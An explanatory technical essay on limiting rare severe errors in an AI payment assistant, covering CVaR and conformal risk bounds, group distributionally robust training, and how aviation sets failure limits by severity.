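Expected harm is a sensible target when the harms are comparable and the people who suffer them can be compensated. For example, a wrong payment and an hour of wasted staff time both cost a firm money. If the firm handles many requests and no single error is large compared with its resources, its total loss will usually be close to the expected total, and it can budget or insure for that amount.

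In this case, refusing to trade one harm against another is wasteful. Suppose an extra hour of review would prevent £300 of losses if spent on large payments, or £900 if spent on routine purchase orders. A strict separate limit on payment errors might force the firm to spend the hour on payments, leaving it £600 worse off. A limit on total expected loss would let it put reviewers where they prevent the most harm. Governments similarly put a money value on deaths and injuries to compare road-safety measures.

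The argument is weaker when the harm falls on people who never agreed to the trade-off or can't be compensated. Sparing other people 1,000 small inconveniences doesn't make up for a patient's death, even if the weights treat the two as equal. Expected harm is also inadequate when a few errors could ruin the firm. A firm that expects five wrong payments a year could still fail if ten would bankrupt it, because independent errors with that average would reach ten or more in about 3% of years. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends conformal risk control to conditional value at risk, the average loss over a stated worst fraction of cases, but still requires that the loss never rise as the system becomes more cautious.

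## Do bounds on tail risk reach the worst cases?

An average doesn't show how harm is distributed. In the earlier polyp example, missing a tenth of every polyp gives the same average loss as missing one polyp in ten entirely. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a specified percentage of the worst cases, distinguishes them. Over the worst 10% of images, the average loss is 10% in the first scenario and 100% in the second.

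A limit on CVaR also protects every group above a certain size, including groups nobody has thought of. But CVaR still averages catastrophes rarer than the chosen fraction with harmless cases.

### How CVaR works

Suppose six of ten requests cause no loss and the other four cause losses of 1, 1, 4 and 10. The 80% quantile is the smallest value that at least 80% of the losses don't exceed, which is 1. In finance this is called value at risk. It would still be 1 if the largest loss were 10,000, because a quantile doesn't depend on the size of the losses above it. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) for the worst 20% is the average of the two largest losses, which is 7.

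Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula for CVaR in 2000 that most later methods use. For a loss L and a worst fraction q,

CVaR_q(L) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/q.

Here t is a trial cut-off, and the second term is the expected excess loss over t, divided by q. With t = 4 in the example, only the loss of 10 exceeds the cut-off, by 6. The expected excess is therefore 0.6, and the formula gives 4 + 0.6/0.2 = 7. Any t between 1 and 4 gives the minimum of 7, while t = 0 gives 8 and t = 10 gives 10. For a fixed t, the formula is an ordinary average, so methods that control averages can be adapted to it.

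### Protection for every region above a minimum size

Let R be any region that holds at least a share q of cases. For any t, a loss L is at most t + max(L − t, 0), so the average loss in R is at most t plus the average excess in R. The excess is never negative, so its average in R is at most its overall average divided by R's share, and therefore at most E[max(L − t, 0)]/q. This gives

E[L | R] ≤ t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/q

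for every t, including the one that minimises the right-hand side. The average loss in R is therefore at most CVaR_q(L).

The designer doesn't have to list any regions. If the average loss over the worst 1% of requests is at most 5, then the average loss on large payments is also at most 5, provided they make up at least 1% of all requests. The same is true of requests in French.

The bound on tail risk also covers sets of cases that have nothing in common except a bad outcome, as does the guarantee Barber and colleagues studied for every region of a minimum size. The bound can therefore require much more caution than protecting a few named groups would.

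A bound on CVaR gives weaker protection to smaller regions. If losses can't be negative, the average loss in a region with a share π below q is at most q/π times CVaR. For example, if the average loss over the worst 1% of requests is limited to 5, payments to new suppliers that make up 0.02% of requests could still have an average loss of 250.

### Losses of 0 or 1

If every error counts as 1, CVaR is just a rescaled error rate. When the error rate e is at most q, the worst fraction q contains all the errors, and its average loss is e/q. When e is larger, the worst fraction consists entirely of errors. So, as *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows,

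CVaR_q = min(1, e/q).

For any α under 1, keeping CVaR at or below α therefore means keeping the error rate at or below αq. This is the same stricter marginal target as in the earlier section on regions of a minimum size, so CVaR adds nothing to it.

*Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) shows how this affects the choice between models. If every available model errs on more than a fraction q of cases, CVaR is 1 for all of them and can't distinguish good models from bad ones. If q is large enough to avoid this, the model with the lowest CVaR is also the one with the lowest error rate.

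### Losses that reflect severity

CVaR does add information when losses vary in size. Suppose again that an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and a wrong large payment has a loss of 1,000. In 100,000 requests, the worst 1% is 1,000 requests, and ordinary errors can add at most 1 to their average loss, however many there are.

Limiting the average loss in the worst 1% of requests restricts how far a reduction in small harms can offset an increase in large ones. The expected-loss target of 0.05 in the previous section allowed one wrong large payment if there were 4,000 ordinary errors, and five if there were none. With a limit of 5 on the worst 1%, the corresponding numbers are four and five, so eliminating the ordinary errors allows only one more wrong large payment.

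But the limit still allows five catastrophes. If nothing else goes wrong, their total loss of 5,000 averages only 5 over the 1,000 requests, because the other 995 were harmless. Whenever at most a fraction q of requests cause any loss, CVaR for the worst fraction q is the expected loss divided by q. A limit of 5 on the worst 1% is then the same as a limit of 0.05 on the expected loss.

### Estimating the tail from calibration data

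The designer has to estimate CVaR from a calibration set, which contains few examples from the tail. In a calibration set of 999 requests, the worst 1% is about ten requests.

Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, bound the whole distribution of losses and then calculate CVaR from it:

1. Sort the n calibration losses.
2. For each one, compute a lower limit on the share of future cases with a loss no larger than it. The limits come from the known distribution of ranks and all hold together with a stated confidence.
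3. Construct the worst distribution that these limits permit. Cases beyond the last limit get the maximum possible loss.
4. Compute the CVaR of this distribution.

The method requires independent examples and a known maximum loss. It also bounds other quantile-based measures, so an auditor could examine a different tail afterwards, within some range.

The researchers tested it on software that lists the objects in a photograph, with losses between 0 and 1 and 500 calibration images. For the worst 10% of images, the best version guaranteed an average loss of at most 0.419 with 95% confidence, and the actual average was 0.207. A version based on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test guaranteed only 0.971. That version allows for the same sampling error at every rank. The allowance was about 9.6 percentage points here because the confidence level also had to cover 500 candidate thresholds. The version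 therefore assigns the maximum loss to about 9.6% of images, which is nearly all of the worst 10%.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, get closer to the actual value with a normal approximation. They calculate the CVaR of the calibration losses and add a margin based on how much those losses vary. They describe the control as finite-sample in their introduction, but their theorem for this margin holds only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration set.

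The researchers tested the method on toxic language. Llama 2 7B generated 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts, and a filter removed responses that a toxicity classifier scored above a threshold. The loss was the worst rating among the remaining responses, or zero if none remained. The researchers set the threshold on 6,000 prompts and checked it on the rest. Average toxicity over the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts stayed within the target, and the normal approximation came closer to the target than two methods from Snell and colleagues. However, the ratings were meant to represent human judgment but came from a second classifier. The test also provides little evidence about rare catastrophes, since the worst 10% of 6,000 prompts is 600 prompts.

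The normal approximation can fail badly when catastrophes are rare. If five requests in 100,000 are catastrophic, about 95% of calibration sets of 999 examples contain none of them. If no other requests cause losses, the estimated CVaR from those sets is zero, and so is the margin, because the calibration losses don't vary. The true CVaR for the worst 1% is 5, so an upper limit with nominal 95% confidence would be wrong about 95% of the time. The theorem excludes this example by assuming that losses vary continuously, but a nearly identical continuous distribution would cause the same failure.

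*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) offers a less conservative method with a finite-sample guarantee. The n sorted calibration losses divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If the examples are independent and no losses tie, every way of distributing m new cases among the bins is equally likely. With two calibration losses and two new cases, for example, there are six ways. The method counts each new case at the top of its bin, computes the CVaR for each distribution, and takes a value that 90% of these CVaRs don't exceed.

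Shi and colleagues measured how often the average loss over the worst 20% of test cases stayed within its limit, using 200 calibration examples, 500 test cases and a 90% confidence target. Their method succeeded in 92% to 96% of trials, the methods from Snell and colleagues in all of them, and the normal approximation in about 84%. On photographs, the new method's prediction sets averaged 3.3 labels, compared with 6.8 for the best of the older methods.

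The 84% figure understates how well the normal approximation works. The approximation bounds the long-run CVaR, but the trials measured CVaR in a batch of 500 cases, which varies by chance. If sampling errors are roughly normal, even a method with exactly 90% confidence for the long-run value would pass only about 86% of these trials.

The new method also can't give a useful bound far into the tail with so few examples. The worst 1% of 500 new cases is five cases, and there is an 18% chance that all five have losses above every calibration loss. The method would then assign all five the maximum possible loss. Because 18% is more than the 10% that a 90% bound allows, the bound would be vacuous.

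### Controlling the tail without a separate confidence level

*Conformal Risk Training* applies conformal risk control to the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. The designer fixes a cut-off t in advance, replaces each loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/q, and controls the average of these new losses. This bounds the CVaR of the loss on the next case, where the randomness includes the draw of the calibration set. The bound requires exchangeable examples and a known maximum loss. For CVaR, some losses may rise with the control setting while others fall, as long as each moves in only one direction.

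The errors the method allows depend on t. With t = 0 and losses that can't be negative, the method is ordinary conformal risk control with a target of αq. In the severity example, with 99,999 calibration examples and a limit of 5 on the worst 1%, it then allows a total calibration loss of 4,000, as before. With t = 1, it allows three wrong large payments and any number of ordinary errors.

The paper tests the method on a battery that buys and sells electricity. A neural network predicts the next day's prices, and the control setting scales the planned trades up or down. With the average loss over the worst days limited to 2, the measured loss was 1.6 for the worst 10% of days, 1.6 for the worst 5% and 1.3 for the worst 1%. The average score, which is mostly profit, fell from 8.6 to 4.3 to 1.8 as the tail got smaller. For the 10% and 5% tails, the best t on the training data was zero, so the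 method was controlling an ordinary average in which profitable days counted as zero. Including the control step when training the network raised the score by 7.2% to 22.6% across the settings tested.

The maximum loss in this experiment, 100, came from the training and validation data, so the guarantee wouldn't hold if the loss on a later day could be higher.

All the methods so far assume that future cases resemble the calibration data. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its method adjusts the threshold after every case, making the system more cautious when the transformed loss is above the target and less cautious when it is below. A second rule updates t. After T cases, the CVaR of the losses that have occurred is at most α + C/√T, even if an adversary chooses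 the cases. The losses must still lie in a known range.

The researchers tested the method on a portfolio of US shares and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, aiming to keep the average loss over the worst 15% of days at 1%. Over rolling 180-day periods, that average stayed close to 1% but rose modestly in crises such as 2008. In a test on toxic language, tail toxicity also stayed close to its target, even when the researchers made the responses more toxic over time.

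The constant C is large for small tails. For losses between 0 and 1 and a target of 0.1 for the worst 15%, the proof guarantees only about 0.26 after 10,000 cases. For the worst 1%, it guarantees nothing until there have been more than six million cases. The constants are probably loose, but the method also adjusts only after a loss has occurred. That is tolerable for a portfolio, which can recover from a bad day. An assistant using this method would become more cautious about large payments only after somebody reported a wrong one, which might take months.

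### Why a smaller tail needs more data

A designer might respond to the five permitted catastrophes by choosing a smaller q. In the table, the limit stays at 5 and the maximum loss at 1,000. The third column gives the minimum for *Conformal Risk Training*, and the fourth gives it for any distribution-free method with 95% confidence over the draw of the calibration set.

| Worst fraction (q) | Catastrophes allowed in 100,000 requests | Fewest examples, average guarantee | Fewest examples, 95% confidence |
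|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 1,999 | about 6,000 |
| 1% | 5 | 19,999 | about 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 199,999 | about 600,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 1,999,999 | about 6 million |

The last column follows from the binomial bound. Even if none of the n calibration requests causes a loss, catastrophes could have a probability of about 3/n. The worst fraction q of requests could then have an average loss of about 3 × 1,000/(nq), and no valid method can report an upper limit below this.

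Raising the limit as the tail shrinks avoids the need for more data but gives no extra protection. A limit of 500 on the worst 0.01% needs only 19,999 examples for a guarantee that holds on average, but it allows the same five catastrophes as a limit of 5 on the worst 1%.

It is easier to bound the tail within a named region, such as large payments. The worst 1% of the 1,000 large payments is ten payments, and if five of them were catastrophes, the average loss across the ten would be 500 instead of 5. Snell and colleagues similarly bounded the worst 10% of nursery-school applications separately for two groups defined by family finances. As with separate thresholds, past payments can supply the calibration examples, but the designer has to know which region to name.

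### Does it help to choose the tail explicitly?

A defender of CVaR could reply that every guarantee averages over something, and that with CVaR the designer at least has to state how much. An ordinary average is CVaR with q = 100%, although few people who report one would describe it that way. A designer who writes down q = 1% admits that groups smaller than 1% get weaker protection, and a regulator can object.

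This helps if the designer knows the size of the smallest group that needs protection. A hospital whose smallest clinic treats 5% of its patients can set q to 5% and protect every clinic without calibrating each one. It also helps when harm varies in degree and is fairly common, as with the partly missed polyps, because the worst few percent of cases then contain enough examples to measure.

A tail bound helps much less if the size of the dangerous group is unknown, or if the amount of data determines the size of the tail. A firm with 2,000 calibration examples might choose the worst 10% because that is the smallest tail for which it can certify an average cost of at most 5. That choice reflects the firm's labelling budget, not how rare its catastrophes are. Saying that the worst 10% of requests cost at most 5 each on average sounds reassuring, so the firm could make the risk clearer by adding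 that this permits 50 wrong large payments in every 100,000 requests.

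## Does training for the worst group help?

Training for the worst group can greatly reduce that group's error rate, though it usually lowers average accuracy somewhat. It doesn't guarantee any error rate on new cases, but it can reduce how much deferral a guarantee requires. Most of the remedies so far adjust the threshold of a finished model. If that model is wrong about half of large payments, it will probably have to defer on most of them, however carefully the designer calibrates it. A model that makes fewer errors on large payments could act on more of them.

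### Minimising the largest group loss

Ordinary training chooses a model's parameters, θ, to minimise the average loss over all training examples. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimises

the largest L_g(θ) over all groups g,

where L_g(θ) is the average loss on the training examples in group g. The loss is normally a smooth measure that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. A simple count of errors wouldn't show which small changes to θ would help.

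Suppose one model has an average loss of 2.0 on large payments and 0.1 on routine requests, while another has 0.5 and 0.2. Large payments are 1% of the examples, so the overall averages are 0.119 and 0.203. The first model is better by the ordinary objective of average loss, but the second is better by the group DRO objective because its worst-group loss is 0.5 rather than 2.0.

The name refers to changes in the mix of groups. The average loss over any mix is at most the largest group loss, so if large payments became half of all requests, the second model's average loss would still be only 0.35, compared with 1.05 for the first model.

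Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, developed an algorithm for training neural networks this way. Slightly simplified, it works as follows:

1. Give each group g a weight q_g. The weights start equal and always add up to 1.
2. Measure the model's current loss on a small batch of examples from each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
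4. Adjust θ slightly to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses, and return to step 2.

If the first model above starts with equal weights and η = 0.1, one update changes the weight on large payments to 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.611 and the weight on routine requests to 0.5 × e^0.01 = 0.505. After rescaling to sum to 1, the weights are 0.547 and 0.453. Large payments then have about 55% of the influence on the next adjustment, compared with 1% in ordinary training. If the losses stayed the same for ten updates, the weight on large payments would reach 0.87. In practice, the loss on large payments should fall as their weight rises, which slows the shift.

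Sagawa and colleagues prove that when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips), the algorithm approaches the best possible worst-group training loss at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their losses aren't convex. The algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of passes through the data.

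### Why the first attempt failed

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on CelebA, MultiNLI and Waterbirds, a dataset they made by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water, so a model can learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) show waterbirds on land, a share close to that of large payments in the running example.

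With the usual training settings, group DRO mostly failed to improve accuracy in the worst group. On CelebA, that accuracy was 41.1% on new photographs, the same as with ordinary training, and on MultiNLI it rose by less than one percentage point. The paper's text reports no improvement, although its results for Waterbirds show a rise from 60.0% to 76.9%.

The reason is that a large neural network can memorise its training data. The ordinary models classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly in every group. When the loss on every example is close to zero, the average loss and the largest group loss are also close to zero, so the two objectives no longer favour different models.

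The remedy was strong regularization, which keeps the model from fitting the training data perfectly, for example by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. For Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues used a penalty 10,000 times the usual size. The table gives accuracy in the worst group.

| Dataset and penalty | Ordinary training: training data / new data | Group DRO: training data / new data |
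|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, usual | 100.0% / 60.0% | 100.0% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong | 35.7% / 21.3% | 97.5% / 84.6% |
| CelebA, usual | 99.9% / 41.1% | 100.0% / 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong | 40.4% / 37.8% | 93.4% / 86.7% |

A strong penalty made ordinary training worse for the rare group, because a model that can't fit every example reduces its average loss by fitting common examples at the expense of rare ones. Under group DRO, it still has to fit the rare ones. On MultiNLI, a strong penalty didn't help, but group DRO with early stopping reached 77.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with 66.0% for ordinary training.

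Overfitting was still worse in small groups. In the strongly penalised Waterbirds model, accuracy was 15.4 percentage points lower on new data than on training data in the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant chosen by trial. This pushes the model to fit small groups more closely. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

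### The cost in average accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues searched more widely over training settings, then compared group DRO with ordinary training and with a simpler method that draws training examples equally often from each group.

| Dataset | Ordinary: average / worst group | Equal sampling: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
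| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The 3.5-point drop, on Waterbirds, more than doubled the average error rate, from 3.0% to 6.5%.

Suppose the assistant had the Waterbirds error rates and acted on all 100,000 requests, with large payments as the worst group. Group DRO would cut wrong payments from 363 to 86, but total errors would rise from 3,000 to 6,500. The assistant would make about 3,800 more routine errors to avoid 277 wrong payments. This is worthwhile if a wrong payment does at least 14 times as much harm as a routine error, and a wrong £50,000 payment easily does. If errors in the two groups were equally harmful, Group DRO would do more harm than good.

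### Does simple rebalancing do as well?

Equal sampling fixes the weights of the groups before training, whereas group DRO changes them during training. Sagawa and colleagues show that when the loss is convex, some fixed weighting of the data gives the same result as minimising the worst-group loss. When the loss is not convex, there may be no such weighting. In their example with two data points, the lowest possible worst-case loss is 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1. Even if suitable weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the original problem.

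In practice, fixed weights often do nearly as well. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each one five times. They added a fourth dataset, CivilComments, for recognising toxic online comments. They also tested subsampling, which discards training examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

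| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Equal sampling | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

Group DRO has the best average only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%, a difference well within the noise. On Waterbirds, subsampling uses only 224 images, less than 5% of the training data, and each pass through the data takes about an eighth as long.

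MultiNLI may be different because few of its examples contain the misleading cue, words such as "never". Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing therefore discards a lot of useful data to correct a mild problem.

Ordinary training also did much better here than in the earlier study (79.7% on CelebA, compared with 47.8%), probably because of the wider search over settings. So some of the apparent benefit of group DRO may have come from a weak baseline.

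The choice among finished models mattered more than the training objective. Developers normally train many versions and keep the one that does best on validation data, labelled examples set aside for this comparison. The figures above are for versions chosen by worst-group accuracy. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues chose by average accuracy instead, the average for group DRO fell by 14.9 points, to 65.6%. Ordinary training had reached 73.5% when the version was chosen by worst-group accuracy.

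A designer with few labelled large payments should therefore put some of them in the validation data, separate from those kept for calibration.

### Training without group labels

If the groups are unlabelled, the designer can instead minimise CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction of cases. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe this as minimising the loss of the worst subpopulation above a given size. At each training step, the examples with the largest losses determine how the model changes, whatever group they belong to.

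Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, use a related objective. They consider every way of reweighting the examples in which the weights w average 1 and the average of (w − 1)² is at most r, and minimise the worst average loss among these. For a given r, this worst average is the minimum over t of

t + √(1 + r) × √(E[max(L − t, 0)²]).

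Losses below the cut-off t have no effect, and squaring makes the largest losses count most.

If members of a group with share π get a weight w of 1/π and everyone else gets 0, the weighted average loss is the group's expected loss. The average of (w − 1)² is then 1/π − 1, so when r is at least this large, the objective is an upper bound on the expected loss of every group with a share of at least π. For a 1% group, r = 99 is enough. Hashimoto and colleagues use (1/π − 1)², which is 9,801 for the same group and makes the bound much looser than necessary.

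A simplified version of one of their examples shows how much training for the worst group can raise the average loss. Suppose 90% of people have the value −1, 10% have the value 1, and a model must predict a single number for everyone. If the loss is the distance from the true value, predicting −1 minimizes the average loss. The majority then has a loss of 0, the minority a loss of 2, and the average is 0.2. Predicting 0 gives everyone a loss of 1, which halves the minority's loss but makes the average five times as large.

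A more flexible model can often avoid such a compromise. Hashimoto and colleagues trained text-completion systems on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English. They then had 1,000 crowd workers use the systems to retype tweets in one dialect or the other. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and the share who would keep using the system from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for the majority dialect. The researchers used these answers to simulate repeated retraining, in which dissatisfied users leave and the system gets less data from their group. They did not observe this process in real users over time, and the workers didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

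Label-free training may also need more data. Duchi and Namkoong show that for some objectives that guard against large shifts, the excess loss shrinks like 1/n^(1/3) with n training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving it then takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of 1/√n.

### When robust training gives the ordinary classifier

For classification, training for the worst group without group labels can fail to change anything. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) studied objectives that allow any reweighting of individual examples within a limit. If every error counts as 1, the worst reweighting moves as much weight as possible onto the errors. The model with the fewest errors therefore also has the lowest worst-case loss, as with CVaR.

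Using a smooth training loss doesn't fully avoid the problem. Hu and colleagues prove that with an unrestricted model and complete knowledge of the distribution, robust training for common losses can produce the same decisions as the classifier with the lowest ordinary error rate. With limited data and two classes, any solution that robust training reaches is also a solution of ordinary training with a steeper loss. A steeper loss penalises big mistakes more heavily, but training with it still optimises for accuracy on the original mix of cases.

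These results don't apply to group DRO because it gives every example in a group the same weight. It can't put extra weight on only the errors, so a model with more errors overall can still have a lower worst-group loss.

Hu and colleagues tested this with linear models on eight datasets, using the classes as groups. They measured the ordinary error rate and the error rate under the worst permitted change in the mix of classes. On a dataset for predicting income, group weights raised the ordinary error rate from 15.3% to 18.7% but cut the worst-case rate from 30.4% to 19.1%. Individual weights left the worst-case rate at 30.4%. On a dataset of satellite images, however, group weights raised the ordinary error rate from 25.2% to 32.2% without lowering the worst-case rate.

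### Noisy labels and outliers

An example with a wrong label often has a large loss, because a good model gives little probability to the wrong answer. Label-free training therefore gives such examples more weight. If 2% of the assistant's training labels are wrong, the worst 1% of examples could all be labelling mistakes, and training would concentrate on reproducing them without improving performance on large payments.

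These methods increase the influence of outliers, which traditional robust statistics reduces. Hashimoto and colleagues note that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can look just like a minority group. In 2018 they considered it an open question whether an algorithm could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data. Hu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to outliers may explain why individual weights did badly in their experiments.

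Group labels help, because a few wrong labels among 99,000 routine requests hardly change that group's average loss. Wrong labels matter more in a small group. Six among the 56 waterbirds on land would be 11% of the group.

Group DRO also can't distinguish a group the model hasn't learned well from one whose outcomes are unpredictable. If half of all invoice disputes depend on facts the assistant never sees, the loss on disputes will stay high whatever it learns. The algorithm would keep shifting weight to disputes and away from large payments, where more training might have helped.

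### Recent work and language models

Newer studies of image and text classifiers still use the same datasets, and sometimes the same numbers. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) repeats the group DRO results that Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019 for Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. Repeated results don't provide new evidence that the original gains hold up.

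*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reran Group DRO and found that it generally corrected models better than DFR, an alternative that relies on a small subset of the training data, but took longer to train. On one version of an artificial dataset called Squares, the model misclassified nearly all minority examples before the correction and about half after it. Its accuracy on the majority groups fell, as did its confidence. The lower confidence would make a system with a fixed confidence threshold defer more often.

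Other researchers are trying to do without group labels. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) searches for hidden groups in five datasets, including photographs of skin lesions. But choosing the final model without group labels is still difficult. *SAGE* (2026) lists results for JTT, which trains one model, then trains a second with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. On CelebA, JTT's worst-group accuracy is 81.1% if the validation data have group labels and 40.6% if they don't. The difference can't be seen in average accuracy, which is 88.0% in both cases.

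Researchers have also adapted the objective to language models. Developers often train these models on pairs of responses, labelled with the one people preferred. According to *FinRegQA-EU* (2026), a method by Ramesh and colleagues minimises the worst group's loss on such preferences and adjusts for group size so that small groups aren't disadvantaged. For the assistant, one group could be preferences about large payments.

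*TPO* (2026) adds protection against changes in prompts and preference labels. Standard preference training can keep widening the gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses, but this method has a finite optimal gap. That might limit the kind of overfitting that made group DRO fail at first. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) deals only with unreliable rankings of responses. It reports better results with noisy labels and little drop in performance with clean ones, but it isn't designed to protect a rare group.

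The accuracy gains described above come mostly from classifiers with four or six known groups, each with a known misleading cue. A language model that handles payments, code and medical questions has many more ways to fail, and its developers know only some of them. It is therefore uncertain whether gains of 10 to 40 percentage points would carry over to such a model.

### Combining training with calibration

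A low worst-group training loss does not guarantee a low error rate on new examples from that group. A Waterbirds model trained with group DRO classified every training image correctly but still misclassified about 23% of new images in its worst group.

Training and calibration have to split a group's labelled examples, so a small group limits both. If a designer has 100 labelled large payments and sets aside the 49 needed for a 2% bound, 51 are left for training and choosing a model.

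But worst-group training and a separate threshold complement each other. Suppose the assistant would get 10% of large payments wrong if it never deferred, and its risk score doesn't indicate which ones. With a separate threshold and a 2% target, it could act on about a fifth of them, because 10% of a fifth is 2%. Reviewers would have to handle about 800 of the 1,000 payments. If worst-group training cut the error rate to 4%, the assistant could act on about half, and reviewers would handle about 500. Both cases would have the same guarantee of at most 20 wrong payments in expectation.

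Worst-group training can also make deferral work better in the rare group. When Jones and colleagues repeated their abstention tests on models trained with group DRO, accuracy in the worst group rose consistently as the models abstained more, even on CelebA, where it had fallen with ordinary training. They used a single confidence threshold and did not test separate calibration for each group.

Training for the worst group can lower average accuracy enough to add more reviews than it avoids. Suppose the error rate on routine requests rises from 1.5% to 3%, and these requests also have a 2% target and an uninformative risk score. The assistant could previously act on all 99,000, but now it must defer on about a third, which adds 33,000 reviews to avoid 300. A useful risk score would make the increase much smaller, but the designer should still count deferrals in every group before switching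 models.

If software can recognise large payments, the designer can avoid this drawback by using the new model for them and the old one for everything else. If reviewers can identify the dangerous group only afterwards, the designer has to apply the lowest of the groups' thresholds to all requests, so a model that does better in the worst group could reduce deferral on routine requests too.

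## How does aviation set failure targets by severity?

Aviation regulators set a separate limit for each way an aircraft's systems can fail, with stricter limits for worse consequences. Airlines can decide how often a passenger's video screen may fail. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen to any aircraft of that type. The methods in earlier sections estimate error rates from labelled cases, but aircraft manufacturers can't collect a calibration set of crashes, so they calculate the risk mostly from the design and from the failure records of its parts.

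In the United States, the main rule is 14 CFR 25.1309, a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard for airliners and other large aircraft. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) contains the current text, in force since September 2024. The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains how manufacturers can comply. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has a closely matching rule in CS-25, its standard for large aircraft. For detailed methods, the FAA accepts two industry guides from the engineering body SAE, ARP4754 and ARP4761, whose 2023 editions are ARP4754B and ARP4761A.

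### Naming and classifying failures

The work begins with a functional hazard assessment, which engineers carry out early in the design:

1. List what the aircraft and each of its systems are supposed to do.
2. For each function, ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked wrongly. The FAA calls each such outcome a failure condition.
3. Classify the condition by its effect on the aircraft, the people on board and the crew's workload, allowing for bad weather and the phase of flight.
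4. Look up the highest probability allowed for that class.
5. Show that the design stays below it.

For example, engineers might treat the loss of one airspeed display and a wrong airspeed on every display as separate failure conditions. The second is probably more dangerous, because the pilots may not realise anything is wrong. Engineers also have to consider conditions in combination, since several minor ones can together cause a catastrophe.

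The table gives the five classes and the limits in the advisory circular.

| Class | Typical effect | Allowed frequency in words | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 (10⁻⁵) |
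| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people seriously or fatally injured | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million (10⁻⁷) |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion (10⁻⁹) |

Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failure conditions. For the two most severe classes, the FAA accepts a calculated probability up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are seldom precise.

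Meeting the target of one in a billion on paper does not satisfy the rule if experience indicates that the catastrophic condition can happen. The FAA describes the numbers as a supplement to engineering judgment.

The aviation rule applies its limit to each catastrophic failure condition separately. A manufacturer that halves the rate of minor failures gets no extra allowance for catastrophic ones, and a manufacturer that is well below the limit on one catastrophic condition must still meet it on the others. Under a severity-weighted loss, fewer small errors could offset a catastrophe.

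### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic conditions dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. As the FAA tells it, British regulators started from the accident rate of the time and worked down:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. The regulators therefore wanted fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours.
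3. Proving this for all possible causes together was impractical. The regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one in a billion per hour.

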